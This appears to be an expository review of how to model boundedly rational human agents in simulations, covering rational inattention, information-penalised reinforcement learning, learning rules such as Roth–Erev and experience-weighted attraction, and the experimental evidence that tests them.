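Suppose the driver gains 1 for taking the highway when it is clear or the back road when the highway is jammed, and 0 otherwise, with λ = 1. If the two conditions are equally likely, p(a) is one half for each road, and she chooses correctly with probability e/(e + 1), or 73%. Subtracting her attention cost of 0.11 leaves 0.62, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.31 for following the sign every time.

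If the highway is clear on nine evenings in ten, the calculation again starts from an even split, but the share of evenings on which she takes the highway rises to 68%, then 81%, then 89%, and finally 100%. She stops reading the sign and is right 90% of the time without it. Under softmax with a uniform default, she would still choose correctly only 73% of the time, so she would take the back road on 27% of the evenings when the highway was clear.

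| Evenings with a clear highway | Takes highway when clear | Takes back road when jammed | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 60% | 87% | 52% | 73% |
| 90% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

In the first two rows, the highway is clear on 73% of the evenings when she takes it. At this price of attention, being surer than that isn't worth it. If the highway is clear on more than 73% of all evenings, she is already surer than that without looking, so she doesn't look.

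A traffic planner would therefore get different predictions about roadworks from the two models. If roadworks raise the share of jammed evenings from 10% to 40%, a rationally inattentive driver starts to read the sign once she has had time to learn about the change, while a softmax driver with a uniform default responds to the sign as before.

The formula penalises how much actions depend on observations, which is not quite the same as penalising attention. A driver who studies the sign for a minute but takes her usual road whatever it says incurs no penalty.

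### Learning with a price on information

Mutual information is easy to compute for two roads and two road conditions. In a large simulation it can take too much computation, because it requires the agent's average behaviour over everything it might observe. *Solving Dynamic Principal-Agent Problems with a Rationally Inattentive Principal* (Mu, Zheng and Trott, 2022) introduces a framework called rationally inattentive reinforcement learning (RIRL), which estimates the mutual information from samples while the agent learns.

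RIRL trains an extra model, a discriminator, to tell whether an observation and an action come from the same moment or were shuffled together from different moments. If an agent ignores what it observes, the two kinds of pair are indistinguishable.

For the driver whose highway is clear half the time, a clear sign paired with taking the highway makes up 36.6% of genuine pairs but 25% of shuffled ones. Given equal numbers of both, a perfect discriminator would assign such a pair a 59% chance of being genuine. Her attention penalty on an evening with this pair is the logarithm of those odds, log(0.366/0.25) = 0.38. When she goes against the sign, the penalty is −0.62. Over many evenings the penalties average 0.11, which is the mutual information between the sign and her choice.

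Some information is harder to get than other information. Someone buying a used car can read the price at a glance but has to work to find out the condition of the car. RIRL therefore splits the observation into channels with separate prices. In each channel m, an encoder turns the observation oᵐ into a noisy signal:

yᵐ = oᵐ + μᵐ + σᵐε

The random number ε comes from a bell curve, and the agent learns the shift μᵐ and the noise level σᵐ. More noise makes the signal vaguer and the penalty smaller.

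The signals then go into a recurrent network, which carries a memory h from one step to the next, and a final module uses the signals and the memory to choose an action. The noise levels also depend on h, so an agent can learn to look closely once and rely on its memory afterwards. Its reward at each step is

u† = u − Σₘ λₘ Ĩ(yᵐ; oᵐ, h) − λ_ω Ĩ(a; y, h)

Each Ĩ is a discriminator's estimate. The sum penalises taking in information, and the last term penalises using it to choose an action. Training then adjusts the policy so that actions followed by high penalised rewards become more likely.

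Mu and colleagues had to make some practical choices unrelated to human attention. The encoders begin with almost no noise, because agents that began with noisy signals failed to learn. The discriminators learn ten times as fast as the policy to keep up with it. They also need the memory h as input. Without it, training produced signals that carried little information on their own but revealed the whole observation when combined with the memory, so the agent avoided the penalty on information.

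### A manager who looks less closely

Mu and colleagues used RIRL to simulate a manager who sets a worker's pay. In the simplest version, the manager announces a schedule that gives the average and spread of pay for each level of output. The worker knows the schedule and chooses an effort level by softmax. Output equals effort 70% of the time. The manager's reward is output minus pay, minus λ times the mutual information between output and pay. Variation in pay for the same output represents a manager who is unsure how much the worker produced.

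As the manager's cost of attention rose, pay depended less on output and profits fell. The link between pay and output weakened at lower attention costs when the worker's choices were more random, because such a worker responds less to pay and the manager gains less from watching closely.

In 1976, the economist James Mirrlees worked out the best pay schedule for a similar problem. Mu and colleagues fitted his formula to their schedules and found an r² of at least 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit. But they let four numbers in the formula vary, so it could fit many smooth curves. One of the four, the worker's aversion to risk, provides a stricter check because its true value was known to be 2. The fit gave 2.19 for one type of worker, but the estimate tended to rise as the worker's choices became less random.

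A worker could be better off under an inattentive manager, but only over a range of attention costs, because a manager who pays no attention at all does best to pay no wages, whatever the worker produces. The range was generally wider for workers who chose their effort more accurately.

The zero-pay schedule also explains why the researchers could not reward entropy instead, as many training algorithms do. Paying everyone nothing requires no attention, so a manager should never do worse than that, however large the penalty on attention. As λ rose, profits fell towards this floor with mutual information but soon dropped below it with an entropy bonus. An entropy bonus implies a uniform default, so it pushes the manager to vary pay at random, whereas mutual information lets zero become the default.

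The second simulation has four workers, each with one of five ability levels that the manager cannot see. At every step the manager sets each worker's hourly wage, and the worker then chooses hours and effort:

output = hours × (ability + effort)

Effort makes the work more unpleasant for the worker and doesn't raise their income in that step. It benefits them only if the manager mistakes it for ability and raises their wage later. The manager can see hours and total output without using any attention, but seeing each person's output or effort takes attention.

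The manager learned to look at individual output mainly in the first steps, and to look more closely when the job would last longer. That makes sense because ability never changes, so early information stays useful.

When individual output took a lot of attention to observe, wages became more equal and higher on average. Mu and colleagues think this happened because underpaying an able worker costs the manager more than overpaying a less able one. Profits fell and the average worker gained, but the most able workers lost.

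When effort took a lot of attention to observe, the effect was the opposite. A less able worker could now work harder to pass for an able one, and an able worker then had to work harder to stand out. Everyone put in more effort while wages hardly changed, so the manager got more output and the workers were worse off. If individual output also took a lot of attention to observe, this effect disappeared, since workers had little reason to improve output the manager didn't look at.

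A modeller who gave the manager the same penalty for using any kind of information would miss this contrast. But Mu and colleagues used no human data, so they have shown only what inattentive managers would do if the theory were right. The workers in the second simulation had no penalty for attention, so they could exploit the manager's blind spots more skilfully than real employees might. Mu and colleagues warn against using the framework for real decisions yet.

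### A running record of past actions

RIRL needs several neural networks. *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (Wu and Sims, 2026) penalises the use of information in a much simpler algorithm, MI-SARSA. (This Sims is a cognitive scientist, not the economist.) Like Q-learning, SARSA is a form of temporal-difference learning, but it updates its estimates using the next action the agent actually takes rather than the best one available.

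The agent starts with equal default probabilities p(a) for all actions and values of zero. After each action aₜ in state sₜ, it receives a reward rₜ and arrives in a new state sₜ₊₁. It first moves its default a little towards what it has just done:

p(a) ← (1 − η)p(a) + η·1[a = aₜ]

The last term adds η to the default probability of the action the agent took and nothing to the others. With η = 0.01, a default probability of 20% rises to 20.8% if the agent takes that action and falls to 19.8% if it doesn't.

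It then charges itself for departing from the default:

r̂ₜ = rₜ − λ[log π(aₜ|sₜ) − log p(aₜ)]

If an agent goes up 90% of the time in one square but only 20% of the time overall, the penalty for going up in that square is λ log 4.5, or about 1.5λ. In a square where it goes up 20% of the time, the same as its overall rate, the penalty is zero.

Finally, it picks its next action aₜ₊₁ by softmax and updates the value of the previous one:

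Q(sₜ,aₜ) ← Q(sₜ,aₜ) + α[r̂ₜ + γQ(sₜ₊₁,aₜ₊₁) − Q(sₜ,aₜ)]

This is not quite the policy that rational inattention prescribes. The softmax step has its own temperature τ, a second source of randomness, and the default affects choices only through the values. For a single decision with no later consequences, the update settles at

π(a|s) ∝ p(a)^(λ/(λ+τ)) · exp(r(s,a)/(λ+τ))

The exponent on p(a) is less than 1, so habit influences the choice less than in the exact solution. In the exact solution, the driver ignores her sign completely when jams are rare, but an MI-SARSA driver would still take the back road occasionally. The MI-SARSA and exact solutions agree as τ approaches zero.

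Wu and Sims also use the penalty to predict how long an agent takes to decide:

RT(s) = RT₀ + m·KL(π(·|s)‖p)

RT₀ is the time needed for the movement itself, and m converts information into time. The idea goes back to W. E. Hick's 1952 experiments, in which people's reaction times rose roughly in line with the information they needed to pick a response. Most reinforcement-learning models predict only choices, so predicting reaction times too gives researchers a second way to test the model against people.

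The tests used two small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses an 8 × 8 grid with holes. It gains 10 at the goal, loses 10 in a hole and loses 1 for every step. In Cliff Walking, on a 4 × 12 grid, it loses 100 if it steps off the cliff. Agents whose actions depended more on their position earned more. A higher λ lowered predicted reaction times in most squares, but they stayed high near the holes and along the path above the cliff, where mistakes carry a large penalty. Wu and Sims chose RT₀ and m arbitrarily, so only the pattern of predicted reaction times is meaningful.

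They then changed the map every 100 episodes, 20 maps in all, and measured how far the agent's return fell after each change. With a low λ the agent learned each map well and did badly on the next. With a higher λ the drop was smaller, but the agent also reached a lower return by the end of each map.

Wu and Sims describe this as a trade-off between robustness and reward, which is somewhat generous, because an agent that never does very well has less reward to lose when the map changes. At the highest values of λ, returns sometimes rose after a change, and Wu and Sims acknowledge that these agents were probably still learning when the old map ended. They did not fit the model to human data, and they present it more as a framework than as an account of how people behave.

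### Do people fall back on their usual action?

In *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, Lai and Gershman (2024) tested the same trade-off on 200 people recruited online. They use "policy compression" to mean simplifying a policy by making it depend less on the state. Their formula is the rational-inattention policy given above, with the agent's own average behaviour as the default.

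In each task, people saw one of three images and pressed one of three keys, usually within two seconds. They had to learn the right key for each image from feedback. The researchers designed the tasks so that policy compression predicted a bias towards a particular key and ordinary reinforcement learning predicted none.

In one condition, one image appeared three times as often as each of the other two, so its correct key became the one people pressed most. The other two images each had two equally bad wrong keys. When people made a mistake on these images, they pressed the common key more often than the other wrong one. The effect was small, at 0.25 standard deviations for one image and 0.15 for the other, and it did not appear when all the images were equally frequent.

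The bias was stronger when one key was correct for all three images and two of the images had an equally good second key. People preferred the shared key, by 0.31 and 0.34 standard deviations. Their choices depended less on the image than in the control condition, yet they earned more.

Another test halved the time limit to one second. People's choices then depended less on the image. They pressed the common key more often where it was wrong, but did not press other wrong keys more often. Softmax with a higher λ and a uniform default would have made all mistakes more frequent, so this is good evidence that people under time pressure fall back on what they usually do.

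People whose choices depended more on the image also took longer to respond, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.67 across the tasks, which agrees with MI-SARSA's formula for reaction time. But people got faster with practice, even in conditions where their choices came to depend more on the image and the formula would predict that they slow down. Lai and Gershman had to add the entropy of the policy to their own model of response times, so that it predicts faster responses as people become surer which key to press.

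Their model also left a good deal unexplained. Most people earned less than the best possible reward for the complexity of their policies, which the researchers attributed to errors that the common key does not account for. Several versions of the model fitted almost equally well. The one that best reproduced the course of learning included both a limit on capacity and a level of reward that the person was content with, as in Simon's satisficing. A person who tends to repeat frequent actions would also show much the same bias without weighing reward against complexity.

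### More images to remember

Information costs should also matter when people have more to learn. The psychologists Anne Collins and Michael Frank developed a task that varies the number of images, known as the set size. *Modeling decision dynamics disentangles working memory, cognitive control and reinforcement learning* describes a version with two to five images in each block. Each image appears ten times, and people learn by trial and error which of three keys goes with it.

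Ordinary reinforcement learning updates each image separately, so accuracy after five tries at an image should not depend on how many other images there are. However, *Striatal dopamine can enhance both fast working memory, and slow reinforcement learning* reports that people's accuracy rose with each repetition of an image, but was lower and rose more slowly in larger sets. The usual explanation is that people keep some answers in working memory, which can hold only a few.

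Lai and Gershman suggest instead that people spread a fixed resource over more images and so respond less precisely to each. They reanalysed an earlier set-size experiment with 40 people and found that mistakes favoured the common key at every set size. The bias grew slightly in larger sets, though not steadily.

The mutual information between image and key does not by itself explain why larger sets are harder. A perfect policy has a mutual information of log 3 whether there are three images with a key each or six images with two to a key. So once the agent has finished learning, the same λ gives the same accuracy in both cases. The formula accounts for the number of keys a person has to choose between, but not for remembering which images go with each key.

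*A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* (Collins, 2025) reanalysed seven data sets with 594 people. A combination of fast working memory and a slower, habit-like process explained their learning best, and neither part worked like standard reinforcement learning. A stand-in agent with an attention cost could therefore show the right bias towards common actions but still fail to match people when the number of things to remember changes.

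### Counting red balls

A driver's attention is hard to observe, but an experimenter who knows the right answer can work out from people's mistakes how much information they used. In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2018) showed students a screen of 100 red and blue balls and paid them for their answers according to how many balls were red. There was no time limit, so anyone willing to count could get every answer right. Most payments were in points that raised the chance of winning a cash prize.

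Dean and Neligh first checked whether people adjust their attention at all. In this experiment, 28 students chose between a safe 50 points and a gamble that paid 52 or 55 points if 51 balls were red, but only 30 or 40 if 49 were. The students had little to gain from looking closely. The researchers then added an option that paid 100 points with 49 red balls and nothing with 51, which made it worthwhile to find out how many were red. Students who looked would sometimes find 51, in which case the original gamble was best. When there were 51, the share who chose that gamble rose from 28% to 56%.

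Softmax with fixed utilities cannot produce this result, because adding an option can only lower the probability of choosing the others. The same is true of any model in which people get a fixed amount of information and then choose as well as they can, so the students must have looked harder when there was more to gain.

Students' accuracy rose less with the reward than mutual information predicts. Another 52 students had to say whether 49 or 51 balls were red, with 5, 40, 70 or 95 points for a correct answer. Average accuracy rose from 67% at the lowest reward to 75% at the highest. Under the formula, the log odds of a correct answer are proportional to the reward. A λ that gives 67% accuracy for 5 points would therefore give 99.7% for 40, while a λ that gives 75% for 95 points would give only 51% for 5.

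Averaging over people with different attention costs can make a group respond more slowly to rising rewards than any of its members, so Dean and Neligh also tested individuals. Of 221 comparisons between two reward levels, 66 showed a significantly slower response than predicted and 8 a significantly faster one. The broader theory held up better, as 81% of students had results consistent with some cost of attention, though not necessarily the one tested here. Students also varied widely, with some guessing whatever the reward and others nearly always right even for 5 points.

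A third experiment tested the prediction that the driver will stop reading her sign when one condition is common enough. Dean and Neligh told 54 students how likely each number of red balls was, and raised the probability of one number from 50% to 60%, 75% and 85%. They used the 50% case to estimate how sure each student usually was before answering. Students should have stopped looking and always given the more likely answer once its probability was higher than that. Only 27–35% of the students who should have stopped did so. Among those who should have kept looking, 0–13% always gave the more likely answer. The effect was in the predicted direction, but a simulation that relied on the prediction would have far too many people ignoring the sign.

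The last experiment varied how far the number of red balls was from 50. Its 23 participants won $10 for correctly judging whether there were more than 50. Mutual information depends on the payoffs and not on what the balls look like, so the formula predicts that 51 red balls are as easy to judge as 60. Instead, accuracy rose by about three percentage points for each ball further from 50.

Dean and Neligh fitted the reward experiment much better when they modelled the cost of attention as mutual information raised to a power, estimated at 4.2. Doubling the information then multiplies its cost by about 19. People can form a rough impression with little effort, but improving accuracy soon takes more effort than it is worth. To account for the last experiment, Dean and Neligh added a separate cost for telling neighbouring numbers apart.

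These findings matter for RIRL and MI-SARSA because both penalise every unit of information equally. If a modeller raises the stakes in a simulation, the agents' attention will probably increase too quickly. Replacing λI with a power of I would slow that increase, but the modeller would have to estimate the power for the task at hand, and nobody has shown that 4.2 holds for tasks other than the one with coloured balls on a screen.

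### When higher pay makes no difference

Sims originally modelled people as having a fixed capacity for information, rather than a penalty for taking it in. In that model, higher pay can change what people attend to but not how much information they take in overall. In tasks where people only have to find the right answer, accuracy should therefore be the same at every level of pay.

Caplin, Martin and colleagues (*Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, 2026) used data from three research groups to test whether people's capacity for attention is fixed. They rejected a fixed capacity in Dean and Neligh's red-ball task, in a task where people judged whether seven-sided or nine-sided shapes were more numerous, and in one where people counted between 38 and 42 dots. In all three, people were generally more accurate when the reward was higher.

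Caplin and colleagues could not reject it in two other tasks. In one, people judged whether three or four of seven equations were correct. That task had only two levels of reward, and people were already right more than 80% of the time at the lower one, so they had little room to improve. In the other, 81 people judged whether an angle was 35, 40, 45, 50 or 55 degrees, and their accuracy hardly changed with the reward. The same people had counted dots more accurately for more money, but they had no equivalent way to check an angle by trying harder.

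A modeller may therefore need to give one agent both kinds of limit, a penalty for paying attention and fixed noise in its observations. The penalty makes sense for reading a traffic sign, because a driver can read it more carefully if being late would mean missing a job interview. Fixed noise would be the better model for judging the speed of an oncoming car in the dark, where wanting to get it right may not help her much.

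## Learning from experience and reasoning about others

A retailer who pays full attention and never slips can still order badly because she has played only two rounds. Slow learning is a separate limit from inattention and slips, so a stand-in agent should start out behaving roughly as people do and change about as fast as they do.

Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, argued that the path a learning model takes may be more useful for predicting behaviour than the point where it settles. They used experiments from four countries in which people played ten rounds, each against new opponents. In the ultimatum game, a proposer demands part of 1,000 tokens, and a responder either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. In the market game, usually nine buyers bid for an object worth 1,000 tokens to each of them, and the seller can accept the highest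 bid. If everyone cares only about money, one player should end up with nearly everything in both games.

People soon learned to play the market game that way. By the tenth round, 40% to 70% of bids were at the highest feasible prices, depending on the country. In the ultimatum game, the most common first demand was 500 in every country. By the tenth round it was still 500 in the United States and Slovenia and had risen only to 600 in Israel.

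### The Roth–Erev rule

Roth and Erev wanted a rule that used only what players could observe. Each action k has a propensity wₖ, a positive number, and the agent chooses it with probability

pₖ = wₖ / Σⱼ wⱼ

If the agent takes action k and earns x, it adds x to that action's propensity and leaves the others alone:

wₖ ← wₖ + x

Suppose a proposer divides 10 tokens and considers demanding 5, 7 or 9. Her propensities for these demands start at 5, 3 and 2, so she chooses them with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%.

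| Round | Demand | Response | Earns | New propensities | New probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | Rejected | 0 | 5, 3, 2 | 50%, 30%, 20% |
| 2 | 5 | Accepted | 5 | 10, 3, 2 | 67%, 20%, 13% |
| 3 | 7 | Accepted | 7 | 10, 10, 2 | 45%, 45%, 9% |

The rejection in round 1 changes nothing, because the rule has no punishments. The temporal-difference update does lower an action's value when the payoff is below expectations. Learning from propensities also slows automatically as they grow. Earning 5 in round 2 raised the probability of demanding 5 from 50% to 67%, but if the propensities had already added up to 100, the probability would have risen only to 52%. Psychologists find the same pattern in people, who improve quickly at first and then more slowly.

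Roth and Erev also tried versions with experimentation and forgetting. With an experimentation rate of 0.1, a proposer who earns 7 adds 6.3 to her propensity to repeat the demand she made and 0.35 to her propensity to make each neighbouring demand. With a forgetting rate of 0.001, every propensity shrinks by a thousandth each round, so old payoffs eventually stop slowing new learning.

The rule includes no preference for fairness, but its agents did not approach the equilibrium of the ultimatum game in any realistic number of rounds. A responder who accepts a demand of 9 earns only 1 token, so she learns very slowly to accept such demands. A proposer who demands 9 and is rejected earns nothing, while a demand of 5 usually earns 5, so he soon stops demanding 9. When Roth and Erev started the agents from people's first-round choices in each country, behaviour in the simulated countries diverged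 much as it had in the real ones.

Versions of the rule that settled on different behaviour in the very long run made similar predictions for the number of rounds people actually play. Some of the differences appeared only in runs of up to a million rounds. A modeller who trains agents until they stop changing and keeps only the final result may therefore discard the stage of learning that resembled people's.

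The rule needs a number for every outcome, which is hard to assign when a commuter cares about comfort as well as time. In *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (Sun and Li, 2025), a language model read a description of each day's travel and picked out the routes that had gone well. A fixed formula then made those routes more likely to be chosen. Traffic settled close to equilibrium, whereas it stayed unstable when the language model revised the route choices itself. This stability is convenient in a simulation but isn't evidence that commuters learn this way.

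### Payoffs a person could have had

A Roth–Erev retailer who always orders 50 learns nothing about ordering 88. A person who ordered 50 might work out afterwards what 88 would have earned. If her rival ordered 70, she received 37.5 units and earned 187.5, whereas an order of 88 would have earned about 250.

Camerer and Ho (1999), in *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*, proposed a model that learns from both kinds of payoff. Each action j has an attraction Aⱼ, and N measures how much experience the agent has built up:

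N(t) = ρN(t−1) + 1

Aⱼ(t) = { φN(t−1)Aⱼ(t−1) + [δ + (1−δ)·1(j chosen)]·uⱼ(t) } / N(t)

Here uⱼ(t) is the payoff that action j earned or would have earned. The square bracket equals 1 for the action the agent took and δ for every other action. The agent then chooses by a rule such as softmax, with attractions in place of utilities.

For the retailer, an order of 88 gets no credit when δ = 0 and the full 250 when δ = 1, which is more than the 187.5 for the order she placed. When δ = 0.5, the order of 88 gets 125, so she learns from the missed opportunity, but less than from the outcome she experienced.

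The other two parameters control memory. A lower φ makes old payoffs fade faster. Attractions are running totals if ρ = 0 and can keep growing, as Roth–Erev propensities do. They are averages if ρ = φ. The model is a form of reinforcement learning when δ = 0 and ρ = 0, and a form of fictitious play when δ = 1 and ρ = φ. Liu and Halpern's simulated poacher used fictitious play with a limited memory.

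This flexibility requires more information, because the model also uses the payoffs of choices people did not make. A proposer who demanded 7 and got it doesn't know whether the responder would have accepted a demand for 9, so she cannot fill in the payoff for that choice. A modeller who uses experience-weighted attraction therefore has to decide what people can reasonably work out about the choices they did not make.

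### How the models did against people

*Predicting How People Play Games* (Erev and Roth, 1998) tested a learning model on every experiment the researchers could find in which people played for at least 100 rounds and the only equilibrium was a random mix of actions, plus a new experiment of their own. They predicted each experiment using parameters estimated from the others, so the model was not fitted to the data it was predicting. Even a version with one parameter consistently predicted play better than the equilibrium did, and adding forgetting to the model improved its predictions.

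Camerer and Ho fitted their model to part of each of three data sets and used it to predict the rest. The estimates of δ were generally around 0.5, so people gave missed payoffs about half the weight of real ones. The combined model generally beat both of its special cases, although fictitious play did better in some constant-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In Camerer and Ho's 1997 working paper of the same title, reinforcement models often fitted the first part of the data better than belief-based models but predicted the remainder worse, so choosing between the two by fit alone would have favoured the worse predictor.

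Experimenters often choose a game because they expect something interesting to happen in it, which makes collections of such games hard to interpret. In *Learning and equilibrium as useful approximations*, Erev, Roth and colleagues (2007) noted that, in the collection Erev and Roth had assembled, equilibrium predicted play much worse in some experimenters' games than in others'. They therefore drew 40 two-player, constant-sum games at random. Each pair of people played one game for 500 rounds, with a chance to win 4 cents in each round. The researchers estimated the learning models' parameters on one set of games and predicted play in another.

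In one of these games, people stayed far from equilibrium. The first player wins 63% of the time if both players choose A, 8% if only she chooses A, 1% if only her opponent does, and 17% if both choose B. In equilibrium she would choose A about 23% of the time. Across nine pairs, first players chose A 61% of the time in the first 100 rounds and still 54% in the last 100. Choosing A made sense because their opponents chose A about 22% of the time instead of the equilibrium 13%. Against opponents who do that, A wins about 20% of rounds and B about 13%.

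Erev and colleagues measured a model's accuracy by how many other pairs a researcher would have to watch playing a game before the average of those pairs predicted a new pair as well as the model did. For the first 100 rounds, that number was less than one for equilibrium and just over 37 for simple reinforcement learning. For the last 100 rounds, it was between one and two for equilibrium and more than ten for every other model, and by then a variant of fictitious play did better than reinforcement learning. The reinforcement models in this study averaged past payoffs and chose by softmax, so they closely resemble the learning agents described earlier.

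Camerer and Ho's model has several parameters, which may need different values in different games. *The Economics of Learning Models* (Ho, Camerer and Chong) replaces the main ones with functions of the player's experience, leaving a single parameter to estimate. Across seven games, this version predicted new games as well as the original did and reliably better than an equilibrium model with random errors. That makes it attractive for simulating situations that nobody has tested in a laboratory.

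In *Comparing Learning Models with Ideal Micro-Experimental Data Sets*, Nyarko and Schotter paid people to report what they expected their opponents to do. A model that used these stated beliefs predicted people's choices far better than either the Erev–Roth or the Camerer–Ho model, including changes from one round to the next. The stated beliefs evidently contained information that the two learning models did not capture. A simulation has no people to report their beliefs, so it must generate the beliefs itself, and Nyarko and Schotter's result does not provide a rule for doing so.

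The learning rule may also change over time. *Payoff information hampers the evolution of cooperation* (Huck, Leutgeb and Oprea, 2017) reports that people in a long competitive game began with naive rules of thumb and later replaced them with better ones. People with more information about their own payoffs were less likely to switch to rules that favoured cooperation. An agent with one fixed rule could match people's behaviour in the opening rounds but not in later ones.

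### Why contributions to a common fund fall

In the public-goods game that Evans and colleagues reanalysed, players gave less to the common fund as they gained experience. Researchers disagree about whether the players were learning to earn more or losing patience with one another. The answer determines what reward a stand-in agent should have.

Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, attribute the fall in contributions to imperfect conditional cooperation. Many people are willing to give if others do, but want to give slightly less. If everyone gives 88% of what the group gave in the previous round, contributions fall from 49% to 18% of their tokens over nine rounds, even though everyone understands the game from the start.

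The rival explanation is that people start out confused and learn from their payoffs that giving loses them money. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, separated the two explanations by changing what players saw after each round. Their 616 participants, mostly students, played nine rounds in groups of four, where each token a player gave returned 0.4 to every member. Players saw their own earnings, what the others had given, both, or neither.

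Contributions fell from 49% to 18% among people who saw only their earnings, and from 47% to 29% among those who saw only the others' contributions. Contributions also fell faster when people saw earnings as well as contributions. Anyone who understood the game could have calculated those earnings already, so this is good evidence that many people did not understand it.

Before the main game, everyone played one round with computers that gave at random. They knew that no other person could benefit, yet 82% contributed something. Only a quarter correctly answered that the most profitable contribution does not depend on what others give. Kindness does not easily explain the contributions to computers, but they were not necessarily all mistakes, since some people may have given out of habit.

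Payoff-based learning does not explain the whole fall in giving either. Among people who saw neither earnings nor contributions, giving still fell by roughly one percentage point a round, compared with 3.6 points for those who saw their earnings. A Roth–Erev agent given no payoff information would not change its behaviour. Burton-Chellew and Guérin suggest that these people used the time to think or to reread the instructions, processes that payoff-based learning models leave out.

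Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, tested the learning explanation on 237 published games with 17,940 participants. They reasoned that people should learn faster when their earnings depend more on their own choices. With n players and a return of m, below 1, to each player for every token given, they measured a player's influence as

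influence = (1 − m) / [(1 − m) + m(n − 1)]

The numerator is the most she can lose by giving, and the second term of the denominator is the most she can gain from the others. With m = 0.4, her influence is 43% in a group of three and 12% in a group of twelve, where other people's choices largely hide the effect of her own.

Contributions did fall faster where influence was higher. In a further experiment, people put money into a "black box" without knowing that other players were involved, so they could not have been reacting to selfish partners. Contributions fell from 46% to 15% over 16 rounds when influence was 43%, but finished just above 50% when it was 11% or 12%. In *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games*, people also learned when the other players were computers acting at random.

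Burton-Chellew and Guérin cite *The stability of conditional cooperation* (Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral, 2020) as evidence that people's apparent willingness to match others weakens with experience. An agent could therefore both value fairness and learn, although the modeller would then have more parameters to estimate. The choice of model matters for policy because publicising how much other people give should encourage conditional cooperators, but would have little effect on people who are simply learning what pays.

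### Thinking a few steps ahead

In the first round of a new game, players have no past rounds to learn from and can only reason about one another. In a well-known guessing game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to half the average. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0.

Level-k models limit how far players follow this reasoning. A level-0 player picks at random, so the average is 50. A level-1 player assumes everyone else is at level 0 and picks 25. A level-2 player assumes everyone else is at level 1 and picks 12.5, and so on towards 0. *Modelling Bounded Rationality in Multi-Agent Interactions by Generalized Recursive Reasoning* (Wen, Yang and Wang, 2019) cites experiments in which most people chose between 13 and 25, which corresponds to one or two steps of reasoning.

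Their framework, GR2, builds this reasoning into learning agents. The agent learns the value of its own action for each action its opponent might take. To act at level 2, it imagines acting at random, predicts the opponent's best reply, and chooses its own best reply to that. At level 3, it starts one step earlier, by imagining that the opponent acts at random.

In a second version of GR2, the agent assumes its opponents are spread over all the lower levels. Wen and colleagues set the proportions with a Poisson distribution, with a mean of 1.5 in their experiments. A level-2 player in the guessing game would then expect 40% of the others to be at level 0 and 60% at level 1. She expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 25 = 35, so she picks 17.5 instead of 12.5. A level-3 player picks about 14.8, and with further steps the guesses level off just above 13, because even the deepest thinker expects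 some people to guess at random. Every guess from level 1 upwards falls within the range that people mostly choose. The match is encouraging, but nobody estimated the mean of 1.5 from those people's guesses.

Training can undo the limit on reasoning depth, however. Wen and colleagues had pairs of agents play a version of the game in which the target was 70% of the average. After training, level-1, level-2 and level-3 agents all guessed 0.0. A level-1 agent takes only one step at a time, but its opponent's guesses also fall during training, so each step starts from a lower number. To represent a person in her first few rounds, a modeller has to limit training as well as reasoning depth.

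Wen and colleagues counted reaching 0 as a success because they wanted agents that learn well alongside others. They did not compare the agents' guesses with human ones. The algorithm that did worst by their standard looks the most human. In groups of ten, agents that learned independently, with no model of their opponents, ended at 30.2, between the guesses of a level-1 player (35) and a level-2 player (24.5) in this version of the game. They ended there because they failed to reach the equilibrium, not because they reasoned one or two steps ahead.

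### Matching a pattern and predicting a choice

Simple learning agents can reproduce social behaviours such as cooperation and trust. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* describes pairs of Q-learning agents that come to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma if they learn slowly from each result and give weight to future rewards. Under the same two conditions, agents learn to trust each other in the trust game, where one player can invest money, which then grows, and the other decides how much to give back. A selfish partner would return nothing, but people invest about half their money on average and get back about 37% of the proceeds. The review also reports an experiment in which experienced players trusted each other much less when they knew which round would be the last, which fits the idea that trust depends on future rewards.

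Fair offers emerge from Q-learning too. When two agents take turns as proposer and responder in the ultimatum game, responders learn to turn down low offers because this forces the proposer to offer more later. Roth and Erev's model also produces offers well above the selfish minimum, but for a different reason. Its responders don't look ahead, and they are slow to learn that a small amount is better than nothing. In Roth and Erev's data, people met a new opponent every round, so a responder could not have earned a better offer from the same person by turning one down.

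The review acknowledges that other models of bounded rationality and learning may produce the same patterns, and that experiments have not yet tested the basic principles of reinforcement learning directly enough. It calls for systematic comparisons between learning rules.

Reproducing an average is weak evidence for a model because an average contains little information. In Burton-Chellew and Guérin's experiment, average contributions fell from 49% to 18% in roughly a straight line, which a modeller can match by getting the start and slope right. The rule of giving 88% of what others gave matches both percentages exactly, even though those players saw only their own earnings. The experiment, though, recorded more than 5,500 individual contributions. Even Erev and colleagues' careful test compared only how often players chose each action. A player who alternates between A and B for 100 rounds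 and one who switches from A to B halfway through both choose A half the time, so a model could predict that share perfectly and still be wrong about what either will do next.

Predicting individual choices can distinguish between explanations that predict the same average behaviour. Suppose a player gives none of her 20 tokens while her three groupmates give all of theirs, and she ends the round with 44. A Roth–Erev agent in her position becomes more likely to give nothing again, because giving nothing earned her a high payoff. A conditional cooperator who gives 88% of the others' average contribution would give between 17 and 18 tokens in the next round.

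## Fitting a varied population to laboratory markets

A simulated market also has to allow for differences between people, since some calculate carefully and others barely try. Evans and Ganesh draw each agent's processing cost λ at random from a normal distribution, and fit the mean μ and spread σ of that distribution to people's choices. This requires estimating only two numbers, whereas fitting a separate λ for each of 100 agents would require estimating 100 numbers that nobody can observe.

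### One policy for every level of skill

Each agent trains with the KL penalty, so agents with a low λ are skilled and those with a high λ mostly follow their default policy. The default was uniform in the main tests, so the least skilled agents chose almost at random.

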